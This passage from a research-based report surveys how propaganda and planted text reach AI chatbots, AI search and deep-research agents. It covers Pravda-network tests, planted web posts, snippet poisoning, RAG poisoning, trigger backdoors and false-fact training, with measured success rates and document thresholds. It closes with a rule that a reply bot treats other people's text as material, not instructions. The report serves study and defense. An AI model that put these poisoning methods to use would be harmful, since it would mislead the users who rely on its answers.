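The people behind these hoaxes either revealed them or were openly joking. A government that plants falsehoods would prefer to go unnoticed and can publish far more of them. The best-studied example is the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites that translate and republish large amounts of pro-Kremlin material.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation and rates news sites, asked chatbots about false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated them in 33% of answers. It warned that Russia might be "grooming" language models by flooding the web with falsehoods so that they would enter training data or the search results that chatbots use.

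Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a much less alarming conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 English-language questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They used four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave them 416 answers. They checked by hand whether each answer confirmed the false claim and whether it cited a Pravda site.

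Only 21 answers, or 5%, confirmed a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, cited the network, and just four of those used the link to support the falsehood. Most of the others cautioned readers about the claim, although about a third treated the Pravda site as one side in conflicting reports.

The citations depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
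|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard's test | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Matched to obscure Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| About widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all three groups. The chatbots cited the network only on narrow subjects that reputable outlets had not covered, so the researchers attribute the citations to data voids instead. An ordinary user would see such a citation only by asking a very specific question about a neglected subject.

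### Why one test found 33% and the other 5%

Part of the gap comes from the choice of questions. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get around the chatbots' safety filters. The questions from Alyukov's team included three claims that news outlets had thoroughly debunked.

The questions can't explain the whole difference, though. The five questions adapted from NewsGuard produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those five, the rate would have been 13%, still well below 33%.

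Different counting rules probably explain some of the rest. According to Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard counted answers that flagged a false claim as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it. NewsGuard also did not publish its full set of prompts or its coding rules, so outsiders can't recount the results to include only answers that endorsed a false claim.

The overall rate also depended on which chatbots were tested. Gemini confirmed false claims in 13.5% of its answers, accounting for 14 of the study's 21 false answers. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 2%. Gemini was also the least consistent chatbot. Its instances disagreed on whether to support a claim 17% of the time on average, compared with 3 to 4% for the others. A test that included more chatbots like Gemini, or that happened to get more false answers from Gemini, could have reported a noticeably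 higher rate.

The data-void explanation also has a weakness, because only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. At least 17 other false answers did not visibly rely on the network. The chatbots might have found those claims on other sites, invented them, or learned them in training. A model that had learned a claim in training could repeat it without citing a page, so the lack of citations is weak evidence against that form of grooming. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots invented the claims, because several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions, but they call their study preliminary and do not rule out invention.

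The grooming and data-void explanations also conflict less than the dispute suggests. Alyukov and colleagues point out that the Pravda sites translate material indiscriminately and do not seem to seek out neglected topics, but a network that republishes almost everything will still fill some voids. Whether this counts as successful manipulation depends on the operators' intent, which does not change the false answer a user receives.

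There is still good reason not to exaggerate the network's success, because Kremlin campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets. A headline saying that a third of chatbot answers repeat Russian propaganda would help them do so.

### Chatbots and search summaries in 2026

A newer test covered more countries and compared chatbots with ordinary search. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, collecting 180 answers. NPR ran the same questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex.

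On average, the chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the claim at the beginning, analyze it accurately at some point and reach the right conclusion, so the remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. Meta AI, for instance, treated a fake French magazine report about Ukrainian soldiers as genuine and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

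NPR counted only complete failures when it compared AI with ordinary search links. A search engine failed completely if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than the search links, while the AI summaries above those links failed more often. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the narratives they addressed, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of theirs, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

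The Bing result rests on a small sample because Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the 30 questions, while Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27. Microsoft told NPR that its AI answers are grounded in search results, and the failed questions that NPR shared with the company no longer produce a summary. Google objected to the method, saying that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links.

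Summaries may do worse because less research goes into them, although NPR did not test this. When Ray asked a paid version of ChatGPT about a Google update, it went through six rounds of reasoning and limited some searches to the pages of two specialists it treated as trustworthy. A summary shown automatically above free search results probably gets less time and computing power.

The figures of 33%, 5% and roughly a quarter can't be read as a trend over time because the tests used different claims and models. NPR's quarter also includes muddled answers that Alyukov and colleagues might not have counted as support. NPR drew its narratives from ones that NewsGuard had already investigated. All 15 had spread on both websites and social media, so other people also had reason to debunk them. The results suggest that chatbots handle well-known propaganda fairly well, but give little indication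 of how they would handle a claim like Germain's that nobody has yet checked.

Claude's results suggest the same thing. It had resisted the hot-dog hoax, but in NPR's test its failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. Poor sources may have misled it, or there may have been few good sources on those subjects. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that he had found more inaccurate answers in his own work where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

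### Fake research and fake local news

Other campaigns have targeted chatbots more openly. In August 2026 the Guardian reported on a supposed American think tank, funded by Israel, that was trying to make chatbots argue in Israel's favor. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes about a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, published in nine days. Seventy-three of them appeared within two days, and none named an author. An advertising firm had created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. These figures don't show whether any chatbot changed its answers.

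The US midterm campaign provides better evidence that AI products absorb this kind of material. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported in late October that ChatGPT was drawing on sites of unknown origin that covered important House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. A single congressional district probably has few local news outlets, which would leave a gap that a fake one could fill. The difference between the companies is also a reason for caution about NPR's finding that chatbots did better than search summaries, since Google's search products were more resistant than ChatGPT in this case, although both had accepted the hot-dog story in February.

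## Controlled tests of planted posts in AI search

The stories that Lily Ray and Thomas Germain planted on their own sites reached AI answers within a day, but a couple of successes can't show how often such attempts fail. Two research teams tried to measure this in 2026. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University published posts on real websites and questioned ten commercial AI-search services about them for days afterward. A team at Cornell Tech changed what three open-source research programs received from a search engine, without altering the web itself.

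### How a marker connects an answer to a post

Liu and colleagues traced answers to their posts using markers, which are invented names, phrases or numbers that appear nowhere else. If a post says that Little Quennock's museum holds 4,317 umbrellas, and an answer a week later gives the same number, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The researchers first checked that the information was new. They asked all ten services about each invented topic and accepted the topic only if fewer than 5% of them offered a specific fact about it. One service would already be 10%, so in practice a topic passed only if no service offered one. For subjects that people had already discussed online, they applied the same test to the markers.

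After publishing, they recorded separately how many answers linked to one of their posts and how many contained a marker.

A marker shows only that an invented detail appeared in the answer. An answer that quoted the invented number as doubtful would still count, so the marker figures are best read as an upper limit on how often the services presented the invented details as true.

### Eight of ten services cited an invented concept

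Liu and colleagues began in March 2026 by asking the services 120 ordinary questions, which produced 17,211 citations of 6,356 websites. The twenty sites that Wenxin, Baidu's assistant, cited most supplied 70.8% of its citations, while DeepSeek's top twenty supplied only 20.5%. On average, any two services shared only about seven of their top twenty sites.

Many of the frequently cited sites accept posts from the public. The researchers tried 22 of these and could create an account and post on 15 with little or moderate difficulty. They then ran their main test on sites that the services already cited often, so the results reflect favorable conditions for a planted post.

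For this test, the researchers published 27 articles, covering three topics on each of nine sites. They drafted the articles with ChatGPT and then edited them. Over the next seven days, the services gave 1,004 answers to questions about the topics. Of these, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a marker.

The most successful topic was an invented technical concept, which eight of the ten services cited within the week. The study also gives much higher rates for this topic, 62.9% for citations and 32.2% for markers, but these count only answers from the day a service first cited an article, so they exclude the two services that never did.

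| Service | Answers counted | Cited a planted article | Contained a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google's AI search | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |

Perplexity cited the articles in 13 answers but repeated no markers, and Google's service cited them in 15 answers but repeated a marker in only two. Counting citations alone would have greatly exaggerated absorption. Among the four services aimed mainly at English speakers, only Grok regularly repeated the invented details. The samples are small, so the study's margin of error for ChatGPT's citation rate runs from 18% to 57%.

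DeepSeek cited none of the articles that week. Qwen, the other service missing from the table, ignored the invented concept but cited articles on both other topics on the first day. A service that ignores planted articles on one topic may therefore still cite them on another.

### Where planted posts failed

AI services picked up the articles on the other two topics, a familiar debate about whether AI would replace junior programmers and an invented keyboard, much less often. Only three services cited the articles on each topic. Each topic accounted for roughly a third of the 1,004 answers, so about 5% of the answers on the debate and 9% of those on the keyboard cited an article. Markers appeared in only about 1% of the answers on either topic.

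Posts about the debate had to compete with many existing pages. The keyboard is a more interesting failure because nobody had written about it before. An invented keyboard may fill a data void for searches of its own name, but not for a buyer's question about which keyboard to choose, because many pages already cover real ones. Liu and colleagues don't claim to have shown this, and they could not isolate the cause because their topics differed in subject, competition and type of question all at once.

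They repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a theme park, a toy and a bookstore, publishing three posts on each. Nine of the ten succeeded, but the rule was lenient, since a topic needed only one of its 210 answers to cite a post or contain a marker. The averages are more informative: across all 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. For the topic that failed, the services apparently mistook the invented name for something else. All ten topics were invented and harmless, so the repetition strengthens the finding about data voids but provides little evidence about contested subjects.

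The choice of site also mattered. Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known travel destinations. They put one article from each pair on a site that AI search often cited and the other on a site it rarely or never cited. The often-cited site produced the first citation or marker in all five pairs. They then added more posts to the less-cited sites. The best of these sites needed 20 posts before any service picked one up, and a self-hosted site remained uncited after a week, even with 40 posts.

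That last result seems to conflict with Germain's hoax, which worked from a personal site with little traffic. But he invented a contest that nobody else had described, while the destinations were real places with at least some accurate pages about them. His site also existed before the hoax, and search engines may have visited it regularly. Germain's hoax shows that a self-hosted page can reach AI answers, but the Fudan result suggests that his success may not be typical.

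Publishing more posts did increase citations on a site that the services already cited, though with diminishing returns. One post led to 24 citations across the services, and 20 posts led to 128. The test used a different invented topic for each number of posts, so some of the increase may reflect the topics. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of these posts.

### Text added to a page that AI already reads

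Someone who wants to plant a claim doesn't necessarily need a new page. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested what happens when a stranger adds a short comment to a page that AI systems already retrieve. (They are a different group from the ETH Zurich researchers who altered pictures.)

A deep-research agent is a program that breaks a question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a long report with citations. Zhang and colleagues found that running many searches often doesn't protect the agent from a single bad page, because differently worded questions on one topic tend to bring back the same forum threads and videos. One agent retrieved the same video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two products.

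The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The researchers chose topics where people value advice from other users and a dishonest recommendation could be profitable, so the questions don't represent web searches in general.

For each topic, the researchers invented a product, business or service. A program sat between the agent and the search engine. Whenever the search returned a chosen page, the program altered the page's snippet, the short extract that comes with a search result, by adding about 13 words that recommended the invented name. Nobody outside the laboratory saw the added words. The invented name also worked as a marker, because it appeared in a report only when the search had returned an altered page.

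### Returned, cited and mentioned

The search may return such a page, the finished report may cite it, and the report may mention the planted claim. Each of these outcomes has its own probability.

Suppose an agent answers 100 differently worded questions about museums near Little Quennock, and someone has added a comment about the umbrella museum to a popular forum thread. The search returns the thread for 60 of the questions. In three-quarters of those 60 cases the report cites the thread, and in half of them it names the museum. The overall results are:

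- Reports citing the thread: 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45, or 45 of 100
- Reports naming the museum: 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, or 30 of 100

The 50% already refers to every case in which the search returned the thread, whether or not the report cited it, so multiplying all three figures together would be a mistake.

The measured rates for a single altered page were close to these:

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
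|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report mentioned the invented name | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report mentioned the name, when the search returned the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text. According to the detailed results, that range, in the last row of the table, is the share that mentioned the invented name when the search returned the page. Across all questions, 22–37% of reports mentioned the name.

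The agents' designs explain some of the differences. Co-STORM adds every snippet it receives to its notes, so it cited the page every time the search returned it. OmniThink keeps only the passages closest in meaning to the section it is writing, which filtered out some of the planted text.

Results also varied by topic. An invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports when the search returned the page, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in no more than 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the language model was less likely to accept claims about an unknown currency. For advice on weight-loss supplements, the attack could not work because the search never returned the altered page.

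### What the simulation assumed

The snippet test gave the planted text an advantage that a real comment might not have. A typical snippet is about 25 words long, so the 13 added words made up roughly a third of the text the agent received from that page. In a real search, the search engine selects which words to show and may leave out a new comment.

A second test avoided this problem by giving the agents whole forum threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 planted words at the end. The test also altered three pages per topic instead of one. The invented name still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports, even though the planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved. The ordinary discussion around the falsehood therefore gave only limited protection.

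After an early version of the paper became public, a forum about medical supplements reported similar attempts and changed its moderation. The researchers responded by testing 460 questions about supplements that mostly lacked good evidence, again using altered snippets. The search returned altered content for 21.5% of the questions. An invented compound appeared in 46.5% of the reports for those questions, or about 10% of all reports. The overall rate was lower mainly because the search returned altered content less often, as the questions were more varied and a single page matched fewer of them.

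GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, wrote all the reports in these experiments. The study did not test whether a stronger model would notice that only one commenter had ever mentioned a product, whether moderators would have removed the comments, or how long a search engine would have taken to index them.

Zhang and colleagues did not attack any commercial system, because they could not intercept searches that run on a company's own servers and considered it unethical to plant false content on the live web. Instead, they examined the sources that two commercial products cited for the same 176 questions. Pages open to public contributions made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only three of the 748 (0.4%) from OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's product may be much less exposed, although a report's citations don't show everything the system read.

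### Planting text directly in a database

An earlier laboratory result looks far more alarming than either study's. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) got a RAG system to give their chosen answer to 97% of targeted questions by planting five texts per question in a database of about 2.7 million others.

The attacker in Zou and colleagues' tests did not need to read the existing texts in the database or have access to the language model. In the test that produced the 97%, the attacker also knew nothing about the component that selected the texts. But the authors assumed that the attacker could add texts to the database, which is a large assumption. It might hold for a disgruntled employee with access to a company's internal documents, but a stranger on the web would first have to get a post past moderators, into a search engine's index and above competing pages.

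The 97% therefore covers only absorption, not publication or indexing. The test conditions also favored absorption. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only if planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the texts retrieved for a question. That paper presents a rival attack, so its criticism of the older one may be biased, but the point matters on the web, where five planted pages would rarely outnumber the accurate ones on a well-covered subject.

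Tests on the open web are more informative about public posts because they include the steps at which most posts might fail. In the Fudan study, 7.5% of answers contained a marker, even though the researchers had chosen promising sites and two of their three topics were invented. The Cornell Tech simulation is an intermediate case because it used real search results but did not actually publish the posts.

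### Unsupported claims without any planted post

These rates are easier to interpret if we know how often AI search departs from its sources when nobody is trying to mislead it. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April. Google displayed an AI Overview for 13.7% of all the searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

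The researchers used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages that the overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. About 7.0% of all claims made points that the pages didn't mention. The pages contradicted another 2.7% and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled judgments.

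The true rate may be much lower. The program did not read pages on social networks, Reddit or YouTube, so it marked a claim as unsupported if the only evidence was on those pages. If they supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some of the remaining cases involved weather forecasts and school closings, where the cited page had probably changed before the program read it.

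An unsupported claim can still be true, but these results mean that a link beside a claim is weak evidence of where the claim came from. If an AI Overview stated a falsehood and cited a Grok post, an investigator would still need to check whether the post contained the falsehood. Xu and colleagues also found almost no relationship between the quality of an overview's sources and how faithfully it reported them, so better sources would not remove the need to check.

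### What carries over to a bot's post

Neither the Fudan nor the Cornell Tech team planted a bot's public answer. The Fudan articles came closest because ChatGPT drafted them, and they show that AI search will cite text that a model first wrote. However, the researchers edited the drafts and published them through ordinary accounts, and they did not use X or the pages where chatbots host shared conversations. A reader would have seen an article by a person or organization, with nothing to suggest that a well-known bot supported its claims. Nobody has compared how AI search treats the same statement when a bot and a person post it on one site, so the effect of the bot's name is unknown.

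The site's standing could matter more than the author. In Xu and colleagues' data, X, Quora and four other platforms together supplied only about 0.5% of the citations in Google's AI Overviews. That suggests AI Overviews would be unlikely to cite a Grok reply, but half of the searches were about sports, and an obscure question might lead to different sources. Ownership may also matter. Liu and colleagues found that three Chinese services cited their parent companies' sites between 6 and 14 times as often as the other services did. If Grok similarly favors X, a false Grok reply might be more likely to reappear in Grok's answers than in a competitor's.

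The effect of page format is also an open question. The Fudan posts were full articles with headings, while Grok's replies are short. A Grokipedia entry is much more like the tested articles. A Grok reply in a busy thread is more like the comments in the Cornell Tech simulation, where a few words were enough because they appeared on a page that the search already returned. It is unclear whether X threads come up in searches as regularly as the forum threads in that study, because Zhang and colleagues left X out of the platforms they counted.

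Crawlers also have to be able to see the page. A bot's reply may be visible only to logged-in members, and a shared conversation may carry a tag that forbids indexing. The Fudan team used sites that AI search was already citing, and the Cornell Tech team added its text after the search had returned a page. In the museum example, 30 of 100 reports named the museum because the search engine already had the comment. If only one in ten such comments were indexed, the expected number would fall to three.

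## Planted text in training data

The hoaxes and planted posts reached AI answers through retrieval. No one traced a bot's public answer into another model's weights in any of these incidents. A falsehood would be harder to remove from there. Researchers have separately tested some of the steps this would require, starting with whether an outsider can change a training dataset.

### Datasets that outsiders could change

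Early research on data poisoning mostly assumed that an adversary could alter the training data, then asked what damage would follow. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested that assumption and found two ways an adversary could do it. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each developer later downloads the pictures, so someone who buys a lapsed domain could replace the pictures there. Developers also download Wikipedia as periodic snapshots, and an edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy even if editors undo it minutes later.

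The researchers estimated from past edits that someone could have placed malicious edits in 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They changed nothing on Wikipedia themselves, and they expected editing limits and bans to keep anyone from reaching that share. They also checked two image datasets for signs of real tampering and found none. After they notified the maintainers of all ten datasets in the study, six gained the integrity checks they had recommended.

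Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an adversary needed a fixed share, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Each planted document taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular string of characters, called a trigger. Models of every size learned the behavior from 250 such documents, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training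 text.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behavior would survive the later training that turns such models into chatbots. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect.

### Why gibberish is easier to plant than a false belief

The figure of 250 documents applies to making a model produce gibberish after a trigger, not to making it repeat a falsehood. The trigger is a string that appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so no other document teaches the model what should come next. A false claim about a real subject has to compete with everything else in the training data about that subject. To be useful to an adversary, it also has to come up when people ask ordinary questions in their own words, while the gibberish appears only when someone types the trigger.

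The invented museum in Little Quennock falls somewhere in between. Nothing in the training data would contradict the claim, but the model would still have to learn it well enough to use it when questions are worded differently from the page.

Experiments with false claims have found weaker effects. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained an existing model, Qwen3-8B, on documents asserting 40 false facts. The rate at which the model treated these claims as true was 0.08 with one document per claim, 0.28 with 100, and 0.32 with 500. The one-document result is the closest to a single post by a bot, though such a post would be a much smaller part of a full training run.

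Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested a real rumor. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. After training on the false posts, a Qwen model asserted that people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answered questions that did not mention arson.

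This is much closer to what an adversary would want, but the planted passages made up 1.76% of the text in that round of training, about 11,000 times the share in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model.

Some of the model's answers also repeated the story of the arrests without the false number. This makes it harder to detect whether a model has absorbed planted text. Liu and colleagues could recognize their planted posts in AI search by the invented names and figures, but a model that learns a claim in training may repeat it without such details.

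Labeling a falsehood may do little to stop a model from learning it either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on false documents with notices saying they were synthetic and meant to instill a false belief. When asked directly, the models easily recognized that the documents were untrustworthy. The notices reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. If the same holds for ordinary web text, a page like Daniel Griffin's, which quoted a chatbot's error with a disclaimer, might still teach a model the error.

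### How much planted text survives the cleaning

Developers discard most of the web text they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment left on someone else's page would be kept in the training data. This is the closest study to the case of bot replies, which also tend to appear below other people's text.

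They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in several open training datasets. They then applied the cleaning steps used for one of those datasets, Dolma 3. The last column below shows their rates applied to 100,000 pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 2,445 |
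| The page passes basic rules | 28.8% | about 704 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | about 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | about 134 |

The last three rows multiply to 5.5%, so the whole estimate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

Text extraction keeps a page's main text and discards menus and other clutter, but it also removed more than a quarter of the comments. The basic rules remove pages for reasons such as unsuitable length, repetition or too many symbols. The language filter removes non-English pages. Finally, a small classifier scores writing quality.

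None of these steps checks whether a statement is true. A test comment claiming that Australia has no gravity passed them all. The filters also judge whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends largely on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which the researchers did not consider significantly different from 5.5%. Having a language model revise the comments after each failure did not significantly help them pass.

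Graf and colleagues simulated the insertion by replacing existing comments in stored copies of pages with short test passages, rather than posting on real sites. The 3.4% is the share of pages where they detected comments, so it does not account for moderators or spam filters. In a separate count, only about 23% of the pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without an account.

They point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. But their figure assumes that someone tries to comment on every page in Common Crawl, so it is an upper bound rather than a likely outcome.

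For a bot's answer, the figure is about 4%, not 0.13%, because the answer is already on a page and only the remaining stages apply (0.719 × 0.055). An English reply on an English page would probably have a higher rate, since the language filter removed more than half of the pages that reached it. The 4% covers only pages that Common Crawl has fetched, and it is based on ordinary comment sections, not social networks or chatbots' own sites.

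Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tried this on pages that had passed the filters. Planted claims in fluent prose survived in 65.3% of the documents, while strings of random characters survived in 1.2%. Rewriting would therefore remove most gibberish like the strings Souly and colleagues planted, but it would leave many false claims. Chatbots write fluently, so their errors would probably survive about as often as the planted claims did.

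### What small models learned from planted comments

To test whether planted text affects a model, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In the training data, they included a small share of passages that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to two statements that were identical except that the company names were swapped. A model with no preference would favor the promoted company about half the time.

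They repeated the test after instruction training, in which a model learns from example conversations to answer requests. These conversations contained no planted text. The table gives the increase in preference for the promoted company, in percentage points, compared with a model trained on clean text.

| Parameters | Before instruction training, 0.001% planted | Before instruction training, 0.1% planted | After instruction training, 0.001% planted | After instruction training, 0.1% planted |
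|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before instruction training, the effect was clear at every size. In the largest model, the higher dose raised the preference from 52.5% to 71.5%. Instruction training then removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the higher dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining increases in those two models hardly depended on the dose, which suggests that some of what was left may be noise.

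Larger models were also trained on more text, so the same percentage meant about 20 times as many planted words for the largest model as for the smallest. This may be why the lower dose had more effect as the models grew, and it would fit Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of documents matters. Each experiment used only 40 different planted passages. Judging by its length, each passage must have appeared roughly 200 times in the largest model's training, even at the lower dose. A bot's reply would be repeated that often only if people copied it widely, as they did with Grok's "MechaHitler" posts.

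The passages in the table looked like transcripts of a user talking to an assistant. Graf and colleagues also tried passages without speaker labels. After instruction training, these had almost no effect on the two largest models. A shared chat page looks more like a transcript and a Grokipedia article more like unlabeled text, but the differences are too small to say which would be more likely to influence a model.

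These results may also not apply to commercial models, which are far larger and go through more kinds of training. If the trend continued, instruction training would erase even more of the effect in them, but five small models are a weak basis for that prediction.

### Why a preference is not a false statement

Graf and colleagues measured which of two names a model favored but didn't measure what it would write to a user. A model can come to assign a somewhat higher probability to a statement about Boeing without ever writing it. The planted passages were also largely opinions about which company was better, and preferring one company isn't clearly a false belief.

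Tian and Rizoiu found that such scores can differ greatly from a model's behavior. They trained eight models on statements that gave countries the wrong capitals. In direct comparisons of the two cities, the models favored the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. They then had the models answer yes-or-no questions, from which a fixed program worked out the capital. The program picked the false city only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on the true capitals.

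A preference score can also make a model look safer than it is. Some of the models wrote the false capital in an answer even though they rated the true one as more likely, so Graf and colleagues' small scores after instruction training don't rule out an occasional false statement.

### Whether a bot's posts reach a training set

None of these experiments used a public-facing bot's real posts. A test of such posts would first need to check whether crawlers can read them. Common Crawl saves a page as the website's server sends it, before any scripts run, so it misses whatever the page loads afterward. For this reason, Graf and colleagues found no text ads in more than a million ad slots. The archive will also miss replies that a site loads by script or keeps behind a login.

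Filters might also treat a bot's posts differently from ordinary comments. A rule against short documents could remove a brief Grok reply saved on its own, but the same reply might survive as part of a long thread. Researchers could check what remains in open datasets such as Dolma 3 by searching them for Grok's replies and for shared conversations.

AI developers can obtain posts on X without using a crawler. Under X's terms of October 9, 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, users license their text for training AI models. Fortune (2024) reported that an earlier change to X's privacy policy let outside "collaborators" train their own models on user data unless users opted out, and compared this to Reddit's licensing of its data. A rival company could therefore obtain Grok's replies under a contract if X includes them in the data it shares.

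### What X and xAI disclose

xAI's use of posts has grown since 2024. That July, Thurrott, a technology news site, quoted an X support page stating that Grok had not been pre-trained on X posts, although X had begun using public posts for training and fine-tuning. The Swiss data protection authority, the FDPIC, found that X used posts this way by default and had let users opt out since July 16, 2024.

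The company behind Grok has since changed its name, appearing in its 2026 documents as xAI, then SpacexAI, then SpaceXSI. Its July *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (xAI, 2026), written for the European Union, listed "social media posts" among the training data without naming a site. The August version (SpacexAI, 2026) specified posts from X and also covered Grok 4.6, a further-trained version of the same model.

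The company does train on some of its own models' output. According to the August summary, it uses models including Grok 4.3 to generate synthetic examples for tasks where suitable text is scarce. The company decides what to generate and why, whereas a public reply answers a question chosen by a stranger, who may have wanted a false answer.

SpacexAI also lists conversations with Grok as possible training data and describes filtering for quality and safety. It doesn't say whether it keeps or removes the replies Grok posts on X. If it collects public posts without excluding Grok's account, it will collect Grok's mistakes.

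SpacexAI excludes X data from users who have opted out of training. This protects their privacy but does little against planted falsehoods, because someone trying to plant one can choose not to opt out.

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) let logged-in users choose whether the company trains on their "User Content", but "User Content" excludes Grokipedia's output. That choice therefore doesn't control whether Grokipedia's articles become training data, and the terms leave open whether the company uses them.

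Outsiders have had little other information. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI zero on all 20 questions about training data. xAI has also sued to overturn a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. A judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The case has since reached a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief in July arguing for more transparency (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Even if the law stands, developers would only have to publish high-level summaries, which could list "X posts" without revealing whether they include Grok's replies.

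## Defenses for the bot and the site that publishes its answers

A developer can check its bot's reply before anyone reads it, but has little control over later copies or over models that have learned the claim. A falsehood is therefore easiest to stop when someone prompts the bot for it or when the site publishes the reply. Most of the evidence for defenses at these points is indirect, coming from incidents that a defense might have prevented and from laboratory tests on other kinds of AI system.

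### Separating instructions from other people's text

A reply bot should take instructions only from its developer and from the asker's question. It should treat everything else it reads, including profiles, metadata and earlier posts, as material to assess.

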